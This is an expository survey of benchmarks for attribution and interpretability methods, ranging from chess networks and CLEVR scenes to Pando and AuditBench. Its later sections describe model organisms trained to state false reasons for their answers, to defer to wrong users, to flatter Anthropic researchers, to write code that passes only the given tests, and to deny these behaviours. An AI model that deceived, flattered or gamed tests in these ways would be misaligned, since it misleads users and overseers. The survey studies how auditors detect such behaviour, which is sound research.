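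When the network plays a wrong move in a puzzle, an attribution map that highlights the winning combination would match an expert's marks but would not explain the network's move. Scoring maps only on puzzles that the network solves avoids this problem, but a correct move still doesn't show how the network chose it.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) used activation patching to see which future moves influence Leela's choice. One attention head had a large effect in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, but no single head did in puzzles where the first three moves go to three different squares. The squares of the player's own later moves often mattered, while the opponent's replies had no significant direct effect when they went to different squares from the player's moves. Cruz could still read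 information about those replies from the network's activations, so they may matter indirectly. An answer key made from the whole winning line would include those replies, so it could penalize a method for correctly reporting that they had little direct effect.

### Questions about computer-generated scenes

CLEVR is a collection of rendered pictures of spheres, cubes and cylinders, with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" A short program computes the answer to each question from a list of the objects in the scene. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses the same program to decide which objects are relevant.

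For 39,761 simple questions, the relevant object is the one the question asks about. Another 100,000 questions involve comparisons, counting or several objects, and Arras and colleagues accept that no single definition of relevance fits them. Suppose a question's program selects the shiny objects, picks the only sphere among them, and then finds the other objects of the sphere's size. The narrowest key contains only the sphere. A wider key adds the objects of the same size, and the widest adds everything that any step selected, including a large shiny cylinder.

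The cylinder is in the widest key only because the program filters by material first. If it filtered by shape first, it would select all the spheres instead and reach the same answer, and the network may not filter in either order.

The tested network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. Arras and colleagues scored each map by the share of its attribution that falls on the relevant pixels, and by precision@k, where k is the number of those pixels. The table gives averages for correctly answered simple questions. In the last column, every object in the scene counts as relevant.

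| Method | Share on target | Precision@k on target | Share on all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| GradCAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Integrated gradients places 0.26 of its attribution on objects other than the target. This could be a mistake, but the network compares every pair of locations in the image, so other objects may well affect its output. The background in these maps is almost empty partly because the best baseline was a uniform grey close to the background colour, which keeps background scores low, as in AttributionLab. With a black baseline, the share of attribution on the target fell from 0.71 to 0.27.

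Arras and colleagues used the answer key to choose the settings for every method. They tried several variants of each, with ten ways of combining the colour channels, and reported the best. With the settings its inventors recommend, SmoothGrad's share on the target would have been at least 0.10 lower. Layer-wise relevance propagation came first on nearly every measure, including the narrowest answer key for complex questions, where its share was 0.82. Samek, a co-author of the study, is one of the method's inventors, which is a reason to want other groups to repeat the result.

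To check that the network relies on the target object, Arras and colleagues repeated the test with only colour questions, because an object's colour is visible only on the object itself. The scores of the three best methods rose by at most 0.02, and the researchers conclude that the network relies mainly on the target whatever the question is. This argument depends on the attribution methods that the key is supposed to test. A more direct check would be to render each scene again without one of the other objects and see whether the answer changes. The new image would still be a normal CLEVR scene, so the usual objection to ablation would not apply.

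These results are compatible with the randomisation tests, in which GradCAM passed and guided backpropagation failed, although the two seem to conflict. Arras and colleagues suspect that randomising a network takes the test too far from the prediction that needs explaining. Guided backpropagation put 0.58 of its attribution on the target and only 0.14 on all the other objects, so its attribution does depend on the question, much as it picked out the right object in Yona and Greenfeld's two-object tasks. GradCAM's maps are coarse, which lowers its precision on small objects. Its precision rose from 0.17 to 0.55 for targets of at least 1,000 pixels.

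### One example that decides between two rules

Ye and colleagues extended this kind of test to language models that learn a rule from examples in the prompt. Most of the examples fit two rules, and one deciding example fits only one of them. The attribution method has to find that example.

In the add-or-multiply task, the prompt might contain "aa → aaaa" and "hh → hhhh". Both examples fit the rules "add two letters" and "double the letters", because $n + 2 = 2n$ when $n = 2$. The example "vvv → vvvvv" rules out doubling, which would give six letters, so if the question is "i", the answer is "iii". In other prompts the deciding example is "vvv → vvvvvv", and the answer is "ii".

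Four more tasks have the same structure:

| Task | The two rules | Ambiguous example | Deciding example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-distinct | Give the third letter, or the odd one out | aaba → b | kikk → k, or kikk → i |
| Verb-object | True if the verb is "like", or if the object is a city | like [city] → True | like [animal] → True, or False |
| Tense-article | True if the verb ends in "-ing", or if the first word is "The" | The [noun] [verb]-ing → True | A [noun] [verb]-ing → True, or False |
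| Adjective-title | True if there is an adjective, or if the text is in title case | The [Noun] Was [Adjective] → True | The [noun] was [adjective] → True, or False |

In the sixth task, associative recall, the model only has to look up the value that the prompt gives for the queried key, with no competing rules.

Ye and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, on prompts with 10, 50 or 100 examples. They fine-tuned the models to solve each task, except for one that could already do so, and scored only correct answers. Models without this fine-tuning showed similar patterns. Each example's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, except with erasure, which removes the whole example at once. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases where the deciding example ranks first, and top-2 accuracy also counts second place, because a solver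 has to compare the deciding example with at least one other.

The other examples are interchangeable. If a model can answer only when its input includes the deciding example and at least one of nine others, the deciding example has a Shapley value of 0.9 and each of the others about 0.01. Erasure gives the deciding example a score of 1 and each of the others 0. Both methods rank the deciding example first, so the answer key seems valid for a solver that has no bias toward any of the rules.

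For comparison, Ye and colleagues added methods that are not input attribution in the usual sense. One picks the example with the smallest edit distance (the fewest character changes) from the question and its answer. Another, self-report, gives the model the question and the correct answer and asks which example was most helpful.

Edit distance doesn't capture every surface cue. In the add-or-multiply task, all the ambiguous examples have the same length, since $n + 2 = 2n$ has only one solution. A program that picked the example with an unusual length would always be right, without using a language model.

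### Simple gradients and self-report

Erasure was the most accurate method overall. Among the gradient methods, the plain gradient norm was usually best, and integrated gradients was worst on all six tasks. Summing non-negative scores favours longer examples, which could help the gradient norm in some tasks, but using each example's highest token score instead gave similar results.

Ye and colleagues suggest that the path from a zero baseline to the real prompt passes through inputs that no longer pose the same task. Using a padding token as the baseline made the results worse. The comparison also puts integrated gradients at a disadvantage, because it explained only the probability of the correct answer, while the other gradient methods and erasure explained the difference between the correct answer and the answer under the other rule. The deciding example determines which of those two answers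 is correct.

With 10 examples in the prompt, the gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models, while self-report did better, especially on linear-or-distinct and associative recall. A method that works on a small model may therefore not work on a large one. On Gemma-2-2B, as the prompt grew from 10 to 100 examples, self-report became less accurate, but the gradient methods held steady or improved, even though the top-2 accuracy expected by chance fell from 20% to 2%.

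A correct self-report is weak evidence that a model has access to its own computation, because someone who had never seen the model could find the most helpful example by solving the puzzle. A larger model may just be better at solving the puzzle, and scoring its report against the known answer would not distinguish that from access to its own computation.

The known explanation also fits less well when the model writes out its reasoning. In a test with the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-27B on add-or-multiply, erasure's top-1 accuracy was 11.3%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Erasure assigned 82.1% of its total score to the written steps, which Ye and colleagues left out when they ranked the examples. If the model copies its final answer from those steps, they are a correct explanation of the last token. The deciding example may have influenced the steps, but checking this requires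 attributing the steps themselves.

### Why erasure missed the deciding example

Erasure often failed on these tasks, although it seemed certain to succeed because nothing in the prompt favours either rule without the deciding example. To find out why, Ye and colleagues removed the deciding example and recorded how often Gemma-2-2B still gave the correct answer. The table lists the rules in the same order as above.

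| Task | Still correct, first rule | Still correct, second rule | Erasure, top-1 | Erasure, top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-distinct | 98.0% | 0.5% | 56.0% | 58.2% |
| Add-or-multiply | 34.5% | 65.5% | 92.2% | 93.1% |
| Verb-object | 100.0% | 0.0% | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| Tense-article | 98.0% | 2.0% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Adjective-title | 68.5% | 31.5% | 51.1% | 59.0% |

In linear-or-distinct, the model gives the third letter by default. When that rule is correct, it doesn't need the deciding example, so erasing the example changes almost nothing. When the other rule is correct, erasing the example reverses the answer. Each rule is correct in half of the prompts. If erasure always succeeds in one half and guesses in the other, its expected top-1 accuracy is

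$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.1 = 0.55$$

and its expected top-2 accuracy is 0.60. The three tasks with a strong default come close to these values.

In add-or-multiply, the model has only a weak default, so removing the deciding example leaves it unsure whichever rule is correct. Erasure can therefore detect the loss in both cases.

Adjective-title is harder to explain, because its average preference is about as weak but erasure found the deciding example only 51.1% of the time. The model may have a firm preference in each prompt, but for different rules in different prompts. Erasure would then again fail in about half of the cases. Recording the model's probabilities for each prompt, with and without the deciding example, would test this.

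### Which comparison makes a clue matter

A puzzle's answer key lists what a solver would need if it had no bias toward particular answers, but trained models have such biases. A network that answers "metal" whenever it is unsure may not need the part of a CLEVR image that shows the object to answer correctly when the object is metal. A chess network biased toward captures may find a winning capture without calculating the moves that follow. In these cases, an attribution method that gives the supposedly necessary part a low score may be describing the model correctly.

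Designers could remove the clue from each puzzle and keep only the puzzles where the model's answer changes. This ensures that the model needs the clue, but it also guarantees that erasure will do well, so the remaining puzzles fairly test only other methods.

A clue can also be tested by replacing it with its opposite instead of removing it. With the deciding example in place, Gemma-2-2B answered 99% of the linear-or-distinct questions correctly, and each rule was correct in half of them. Changing "kikk → k" to "kikk → i" should therefore almost always change its answer, even though deleting "kikk → k" almost never does. Ye and colleagues' answer key is right about the effect of replacing the example with its opposite, but their erasure scores measure the effect of deleting it.

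Other tasks can also use pairs of puzzles that differ in one clue and have different solutions. A model that reliably solves both puzzles in each pair must be using the clue, whatever its default is. For CLEVR, the pair could be two renderings that differ only in the target's colour. For chess, it could be two positions in which moving one piece changes the best move, much like the altered boards Cruz used for patching. The model may also use other parts of the input, so a method that highlights them as well may still be correct.

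## Language models fine-tuned on a hidden rule

The solution to a puzzle doesn't determine how a model reaches it. Researchers have more control if they invent a rule and train a language model to follow it. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) does this with 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small instruction-tuned model. Each copy answers yes or no according to its own random rule. A third of the copies answer whether to buy a car, a third whether to watch a film, and a third a question about violating a safety policy. The benchmark measures whether attribution, or another tool with access to the model's internals, helps an investigator recover the rule.

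Every input gives values for ten named fields. For a car, five fields have two possible values (brand, colour, drivetrain, interior and condition) and five are whole numbers (year, horsepower, miles per gallon, seats and price). The rule is a decision tree, a series of tests on fields that ends in yes or no. A tree of depth 3 tests three fields on every path, although the order and thresholds can differ between paths. The trees have depths of 1 to 4, and each outputs yes for between 40% and 60% of inputs.

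Zhong and colleagues trained each model on 100,000 examples in about 1,000 phrasings, and kept it only if it got more than 95% of new inputs right in a phrasing it had never seen. They drew the field values at random, so a model couldn't use an irrelevant field in place of a relevant one. Every input contains all ten fields, so the relevant ones don't stand out the way planted shortcut words do. The rule determines only which fields affect the answer, and those are what input attribution should recover. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the models store their rules as trees.

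### From a car to a recovered rule

Suppose a model has learned a depth-2 rule. The answer is yes for new cars that get more than 35 miles per gallon and for used cars that get 35 or less. Neither field alone predicts the answer, since it is yes for about half of the new cars and half of the used cars.

The investigator is another language model, GPT-5.1, which sees ten random cars with the model's answers. Four of them might be:

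| Condition | mpg | Price | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 17 | $37,000 | Yes |
| Used | 48 | $62,000 | No |
| New | 52 | $28,000 | Yes |
| New | 24 | $71,000 | No |

The true rule fits these answers, but so does "yes if the price is below $50,000". Ten examples rule out more alternative rules than four examples do, but often not all of them.

Attribution can help to choose between the remaining rules. Let $\Delta$ be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and $e_t$ the vector of token $t$. The score of field $j$ is the sum of the gradient norms of its tokens $T_j$:

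$$I_j = \sum_{t \in T_j} \lVert \nabla_{e_t} \Delta \rVert_2$$

For the first car, the tokens of "17 MPG" might have norms of 2, 3 and 1, and those of "used condition" norms of 5 and 1, so each field scores 6. The price has seven tokens with a norm of 0.5 each, so it scores 3.5. GPT-5.1 receives these scores for all ten cars, along with their averages and a note that fields with higher scores are more likely to be in the rule. It can then leave out the price and propose "yes if new and above 36 mpg, or used and at most 36 mpg". A second model, GPT-4.1, applies this rule to 90 other cars.

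The proposed rule is wrong only for cars that do exactly 36 mpg, which is one of 51 possible values and covers about 2% of cars. A threshold of 47 would also fit the four examples but would be wrong for 24% of cars. Attribution can identify the fields, but the investigator still has to work out the thresholds from the examples. Zhong and colleagues therefore report F1 for the fields named in the proposed rule as well as accuracy on the other 90 inputs. A rule that named mpg, condition and price would have a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.8.

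Scores for a single input can mislead even when the rule depends on only one field. One of the real models accepted cars below a certain mpg. For a car with 35 mpg, which the model rejected, mpg had by far the highest score, 43.1. For a car with 30 mpg, which it accepted, mpg scored only 2.5, less than price, horsepower or year. The model may output yes by default, with mpg affecting its answer only when the value is high. Mpg still had the highest average score over ten cars, 20.7, compared with 9.8 for horsepower.

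### Relevance patching

These scores for the real model came from relevance patching, a variant of the gradient method. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) developed it in *RelP* to improve on attribution patching, which quickly estimates the effect of replacing a component's activation. Relevance patching uses coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation instead of the gradient.

In a transformer, the method runs the usual backward pass with a few changes. It treats attention weights, the scaling factors in normalisation layers and the gating part of each activation function as constants. Where the network multiplies two quantities, the method passes half of the usual signal back to each. For the function $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), this gives each factor ½, as Shapley values do, while gradient times input gives each factor 1.

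Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared estimates from attribution patching and relevance patching with measured patching effects on 100 prompts for indirect object identification. For the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. They also found an improvement with relevance patching on Gemma-2-2B, the base model in Pando.

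Pando uses only the modified backward pass. It doesn't use a second prompt or replace any activations, so its version is effectively a gradient norm with cleaner gradients.

### What asking the model would reveal

If an investigator recovers a rule with the help of a tool, the tool may not deserve the credit. The model might have stated the rule if someone had asked. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder, and they control for it by training models in three ways:

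- Some models learn to give only the answer.
- Some learn to add the true reason, such as "yes, because condition = Used and mpg ≤ 35".
- Others learn to give the correct answer with a false reason, such as "yes, because brand = BMW and year > 2012". The reason comes from a second tree that has no fields in common with the real one.

The researchers ask the model for a reason by starting its reply with its answer and the word "because", then letting it continue for ten tokens. All investigators get the same ten examples, but only the one in the "asking" condition also sees these reasons. A baseline investigator gets the examples alone, and each of the others also gets the output of one tool.

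Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can add. For the best possible predictor, a tool's output never reduces accuracy. The limit on how much it can raise accuracy depends on how much information it adds about the model's answer to a new input, beyond what the examples, the stated reason and the new input already provide. Accuracy can rise by at most the square root of half that amount. If the model has already stated its complete rule, the output adds no information and cannot raise accuracy.

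This explains why the control is necessary, but it is little help in predicting the size of the gain. A gain of 4.7 percentage points requires only $2 \times 0.047^2 = 0.0044$ nats of information, less than 1% of the information in one evenly balanced yes-or-no answer. Real investigators can also do worse with more information, because they may misread it or believe a false reason.

### Which tools helped

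The table shows accuracy for each training method, averaged over 240 models, and F1 for models trained without reasons. The 90% confidence intervals for accuracy are about ±2 points, and always guessing the same answer would get 50%. The logit lens translates the activations in a middle layer into the words the model would output if that layer were the last. Circuit tracing produces a graph of internal features that connect the input to the answer.

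| Added to the ten examples | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons | F1, no reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
| Asking the model | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
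| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| Tree search, no language model | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 |

Asking a model for its reasons works better than any tool if those reasons are true, but worse than using the examples alone if they are false. Relevance patching improves on the examples alone by 3.7 to 6.4 points. The plain gradient adds 2.6 to 2.9 points; the confidence intervals overlap, but the gain is similar in all three columns. The other tools add almost nothing. Circuit tracing's format may hurt its results, since the researchers had to cut its output to about 200,000 tokens even after filtering.

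The tree search generates 200,000 random decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples and combines their votes on each new input. Without access to the model's internals, it beats the plain gradient in two of the three columns and comes within 0.2 points of relevance patching when the reasons are false. It has the advantage of assuming the right kind of rule, which an investigator of a real model wouldn't know. Still, its success suggests that GPT-5.1 doesn't get everything it could from the examples, so a better search might provide some of the accuracy that attribution adds. The F1 scores for naming the right fields are stronger evidence for attribution, because relevance patching beats the tree search by 10 points.

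Zhong and colleagues also had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, spend about 25 hours trying to improve the investigator. The best of its 78 variants combined relevance patching, asking the model, and simple candidate rules built from the highest-scoring fields. On the car models, it reached 82.7% accuracy and an F1 of 85.0, compared with 80.7% and 80.1 for relevance patching alone. The agent also tried sparse autoencoders, attention weights and other internal signals, but discarded them.

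Asking the "no reasons" models also raises accuracy, from 75.0% to 76.4%. At depth 2, asking them gives 87.1%, almost as much as the plain gradient's 87.7%. *Pando: A Controlled Benchmark for Interpretability Methods*, a retrospective by one of the researchers, acknowledges that models trained only on answers sometimes still give relevant information about their rules.

### Why every method does badly at depth 4

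Accuracy falls steeply as the trees get deeper. All the language-model investigators score between 56% and 61% at depth 4, and a program that copies the answer from the most similar example gets 59%.

The examples are part of the reason. A tree of depth $d$ has $2^d$ endings. Even someone who knew every field and threshold would have to guess the answer for any ending that the ten examples missed. If all endings are equally common, this person's expected accuracy is

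$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - 2^{-d}\right)^{10}$$

The last column of the table shows this value.

| Depth | Examples only | Relevance patching | Tree search | Fields and thresholds known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4 | 96.6 | 97.3 | 100 |
| 2 | 83.9 | 90.4 | 86.6 | 97 |
| 3 | 64.5 | 70.9 | 66.2 | 87 |
| 4 | 57.2 | 60.8 | 58.2 | 74 |

At depth 4, ten examples reach only 7.6 of the 16 endings on average, so even perfect attribution to fields couldn't raise accuracy much above 74%. Attributions can therefore still be useful when accuracy is near 60%. Relevance patching identifies the relevant fields better than the examples alone do, and its lead grows from 6 points of F1 at depth 1 to 23 points at depth 4. However, it still misses more than half of the relevant fields at depth 4.

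Attribution helps most when there are few examples. With three examples instead of ten, an investigator using relevance patching is about 10 points more accurate than one using only the examples, on models that give no reasons or false ones.

### Which field it is, or whether the rule uses it

To see why gradients help when other views of the same network do not, suppose one model's rule uses colour and another's uses brand. If a tool scores colour 8 and brand 2 in the first model and the reverse in the second, its scores depend on the rule, but if it gives the same scores in both models, they depend only on the field.

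Zhong and colleagues measured both tendencies for the five two-valued fields in 80 car models. The table shows how much of the variation in each tool's scores depends on which field is being scored, how much more depends on the field's value, and how much more depends on whether the rule uses the field.

| Tool | Which field | Its value | In the rule or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
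| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Autoencoder features, favouring rare ones | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder features, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens and one autoencoder method mostly reflect the subject of the text, such as a car's condition, whether or not that subject affects the answer. For autoencoders, a field's score is the sum of the activations of all features whose descriptions mention that field. The descriptions of features ranked by gradient hardly ever mention a field, so the low figures for these features may reflect poor descriptions as much as poor features.

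The analysis makes the plain gradient look better than a comparison of all ten fields would, because it leaves out the numeric fields. A price that the rule ignores has an average gradient score of 45.6, while a condition that the rule uses has an average of 34.5. An investigator who picked the highest scores would often choose the price. Relevance patching largely avoids this problem. Its highest average for a field outside the rule is 7.3, again for price, and its lowest average for a field inside the rule is 7.7, for the number of seats.

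### How much depends on the set-up

The gain varies with the wording of the inputs. In the main experiment, the models were trained on many phrasings and tested on a new one. Zhong and colleagues also trained and tested car models on the same wording. For models without reasons, the plain gradient then added only 0.5 points to the examples when the inputs were sentences, but 6.3 points when they were lists of field names and values. Relevance patching added 2.2 points for sentences and 5.2 for lists, so it no longer beat the plain gradient on lists. These differences are uncertain because each comparison used 80 models.

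How the rule is trained into the model may also matter. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the car models and found that fine-tuning had damaged other abilities. Chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's level, and the naturalness of written reasoning to 46.7%. They retrained the models on the same rules with a method that teaches a model to prefer one response to another instead of imitating a response, and the models recovered much of what they had lost. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality recovered most. The released models may therefore have put the logit lens at a disadvantage, though this correlation doesn't show that it would beat the examples alone on an undamaged model.

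Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their rules are synthetic, that they used one small model, and that the investigator can't choose which inputs to try. Accuracy also depends partly on how well GPT-5.1 uses a tool's output. They argue that because this setting is easy, failures in it show that real audits are at least this difficult.

According to the retrospective, the negative results are more trustworthy than the positive ones, because each field in these inputs corresponds to a few specific tokens, which suits input attribution. A rule about the tone of a conversation, for example, would be harder for input attribution to identify. However, the researchers used autoencoders and circuit-tracing tools built for the original Gemma model and did not adapt them to the fine-tuned copies, mainly because of the cost. The negative results therefore count against these tools as people commonly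 use them, but not against every version that someone could train.

### Hidden behaviours without an exact rule

In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues test investigators on behaviours closer to those that worry AI developers. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include deferring to users who are wrong and giving only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to them.

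A one-sentence description defines each behaviour, so there is no list of relevant inputs to score an attribution against. Instead, an AI investigator talks to the model, uses one additional tool and makes ten guesses. It succeeds if a language model judges that any guess captures the behaviour. With ten guesses, the investigator could succeed by luck, and having it guess without access to the model would show how often that happens.

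The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which needed no access to the model's internals, gave the model the beginnings of many texts and let it continue them outside the chat format. This raised success to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little overall. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test input attribution, so their results neither support nor contradict the gains from gradients in Pando.

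One of their cases shows the elicitation confounder. A model had learned from invented documents to criticise AI regulation. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation, 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, and 15 of 16 by text continuation. The information was therefore available from the model's outputs, and comparing the autoencoder with conversation alone would have overstated the benefit of access to the model's internals.

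The benchmarks also differ in how evenly they treat the tools. In Pando, every investigator sees the same ten inputs. In AuditBench, the autoencoder tool returns features from 50 fixed prompts, while a tool that needs no inside access draws on a much larger set of conversations. The retrospective criticises this difference. AuditBench is closer to the choice a practical auditor faces, since an auditor can use each tool as extensively as the budget allows, but its ranking is less informative about the value of inside access.

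In AuditBench, the training method changed which tools were useful. On models that learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, tools with access to the model's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Useful evidence didn't always lead to the right guess. For a model that cheats on programming tasks by writing code that passes only the given tests, the autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. A stronger investigator might have made the connection, but *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from three tools that read activations when much stronger models used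 them to predict naturally occurring behaviour.

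## Tracing an answer to the training documents that taught it

An investigator with access to the training set could use training-data attribution to look for the invented documents that taught one AuditBench model to criticise AI regulation.

Real facts are a poor test of whether an answer can be traced to the training documents that taught it, because a model can learn them from many places. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on Wikipedia, and it learned about 660 of 3,221 well-supported facts, such as the capital of Poland. They then retrained it without the sentences that mention both entities in such a fact, or only one of them if that entity was fairly rare. The second model lost only 261 of the facts.

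An invented fact avoids this problem. If only five documents, all written by the researchers, link a made-up function to its value, the model must have learned the link from those five. Other documents may still help it put the answer in the right form. *DataDignity* (2026) applies the idea to made-up articles and also trains its models on look-alike documents that never count as correct sources.

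### The influence-function formula

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate how retraining a model without one document would change its answers. If $L(q)$ is the model's loss on the answer to a query $q$, and $L(d)$ its loss on a training document $d$, the document's score is

$$\tau(d,q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(d)$$

The gradients $\nabla L(q)$ and $\nabla L(d)$ measure how the losses on the answer and on the document change with the model's weights. The document's gradient is usually larger when the model predicts the document badly. $H$ holds the second derivatives of the average training loss, so it measures how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Its inverse gives more weight to changes that raise the training loss only slightly. A positive score means that giving the document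 more weight in training would lower the loss on the answer.

Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$, fitted to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - d)^2$. The best $\theta$ is the mean, 4, and $H$ is 1. For a query whose correct answer is 9, the gradient is 4 − 9 = −5. The gradients for the data points 10 and 3 are −6 and 1, and multiplying each by −5 gives scores of 30 and −5. The 10 pulls $\theta$ towards 9 and the 3 pulls it away. The formula predicts that removing the 10 lowers $\theta$ by 6/4 = 1.5. It actually falls by 2, because the formula is exact only for tiny changes in a data point's weight.

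For a large network, $H$ is too big to compute. A network with 130 million trainable weights has an $H$ with about $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers and builds each layer's part of $H$ from two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces $10^{12}$ entries with about 2 million. Grosse and colleagues warn that influence functions poorly predict the effect of actually retraining a neural network. The scores better describe a small adjustment to the finished model that changes its other predictions as little as possible.

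Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, treat the network as a linear model near its final weights and use a random projection to shrink each gradient to a few thousand numbers. For a single model, the score is

$$\tau(d,q) = \phi_q^{\top}\,(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\,\phi_d\,(1-p_d)$$

where $\phi$ is a shrunken gradient, $\Phi$ stacks those of all the training documents, and $p_d$ is the probability the model gives to the correct output for document $d$. The inverse in the middle does the work of $H^{-1}$. The full method averages over several models. A much simpler method, Grad-Dot, leaves $H$ out and multiplies the two gradients directly.

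### Invented functions and routing rules

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) to find out which properties of a training set make these methods fail. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on two kinds of invented fact:

- A new function returns the same new token for every input. The documents about function f7, for example, are tutorials, test suites and other texts in which it always returns v7. The query is "The output of f7(67) is", a wording that none of these documents contains.
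- A routing rule sends objects to one of two queues according to one of their four properties. Suitcases with a red strap, for instance, go to the Birch queue and all others to the Cedar queue. The query asks about a valise, a word that does not occur in the training documents, with a new combination of properties.

The main experiments used 50 facts, each with 1 to 50 documents. In one version of the function task, Yu and colleagues added a look-alike for every document. A look-alike for f7 is a single line such as "The output of g7(52) is v7", where g7 is a different function.

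With 50 documents per fact, the models answered 100% of new function queries correctly without look-alikes and 90% with them. On routing rules they reached 96%, where guessing would get 50%. Fine-tuning also weakened the models, as in Pando. Accuracy on a general-knowledge exam fell from 49.5% to between 20% and 34% in the three models tested.

The table shows recall, the share of a fact's $N$ documents that appear among the $N$ highest-ranked ones. A random ranking would get 0.01 or 0.02. BM25 is a standard keyword search that scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words the most weight.

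| Method | Functions, 1 document | Functions, 50 | With look-alikes, 1 | With look-alikes, 50 | Rules, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

### Repetition and look-alikes

TRAK's recall collapsed partly because its random projection had the usual width of 4,000 numbers. With 126,976, recall fell only from 0.97 to 0.51. As repetition increased, the model also read each document fewer times, because every run on these functions had about 1,000 training steps. It read each document 200 times when there was one per fact, but only 4 times when there were 50.

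A low score for a repeated document can be correct. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing one barely changes the model's answer, just as removing one true input of OR changes nothing when another is true. An accurate estimate of that effect would be close to zero for all 50, so small errors could decide the ranking.

The look-alikes share the query's wording and end in the right answer, so a method that credits them could be identifying a real contribution. However, models trained without them answered at least as accurately, so the look-alikes weren't necessary for a correct answer.

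The scoring also favours look-alikes because they are short. A document's loss is an average over its tokens, so each token in a 12-token look-alike has about 20 times the weight of a token in a 240-token document. When Yu and colleagues added up the token scores instead, EK-FAC's average recall rose from 0.06 to 0.44. Sindlinger and colleagues saw a similar effect on Wikipedia, where 22% of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to rescaling all gradients to the same magnitude, which makes a single mention count for more in a very short text.

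TRAK's factor $1 - p_d$ causes a further problem. It was below 0.01 for the real documents, which the models had memorised, but 0.17 to 0.20 for the look-alikes, which they predicted poorly. This gave the look-alikes about 20 to 30 times as much weight as the real documents.

### What the keyword search shows

BM25 succeeds on the function task because a function's name occurs in the query and in the documents about that function, but not in the look-alikes. The gradient methods therefore miss documents that are easy to identify from the text. But BM25, like the edge detector in the tetromino tests, doesn't use the model, so it would return the same list for a model that wasn't trained on the documents.

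An earlier benchmark, from *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022), shows how much wording matters. It has two datasets, FTRACE-TREX for real facts and FTRACE-SYNTH for invented ones. FTRACE-TREX uses sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, annotated with the facts they contain, and tests attribution on facts that a model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. FTRACE-SYNTH gives each numbered entity four names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", which makes keyword matching harder.

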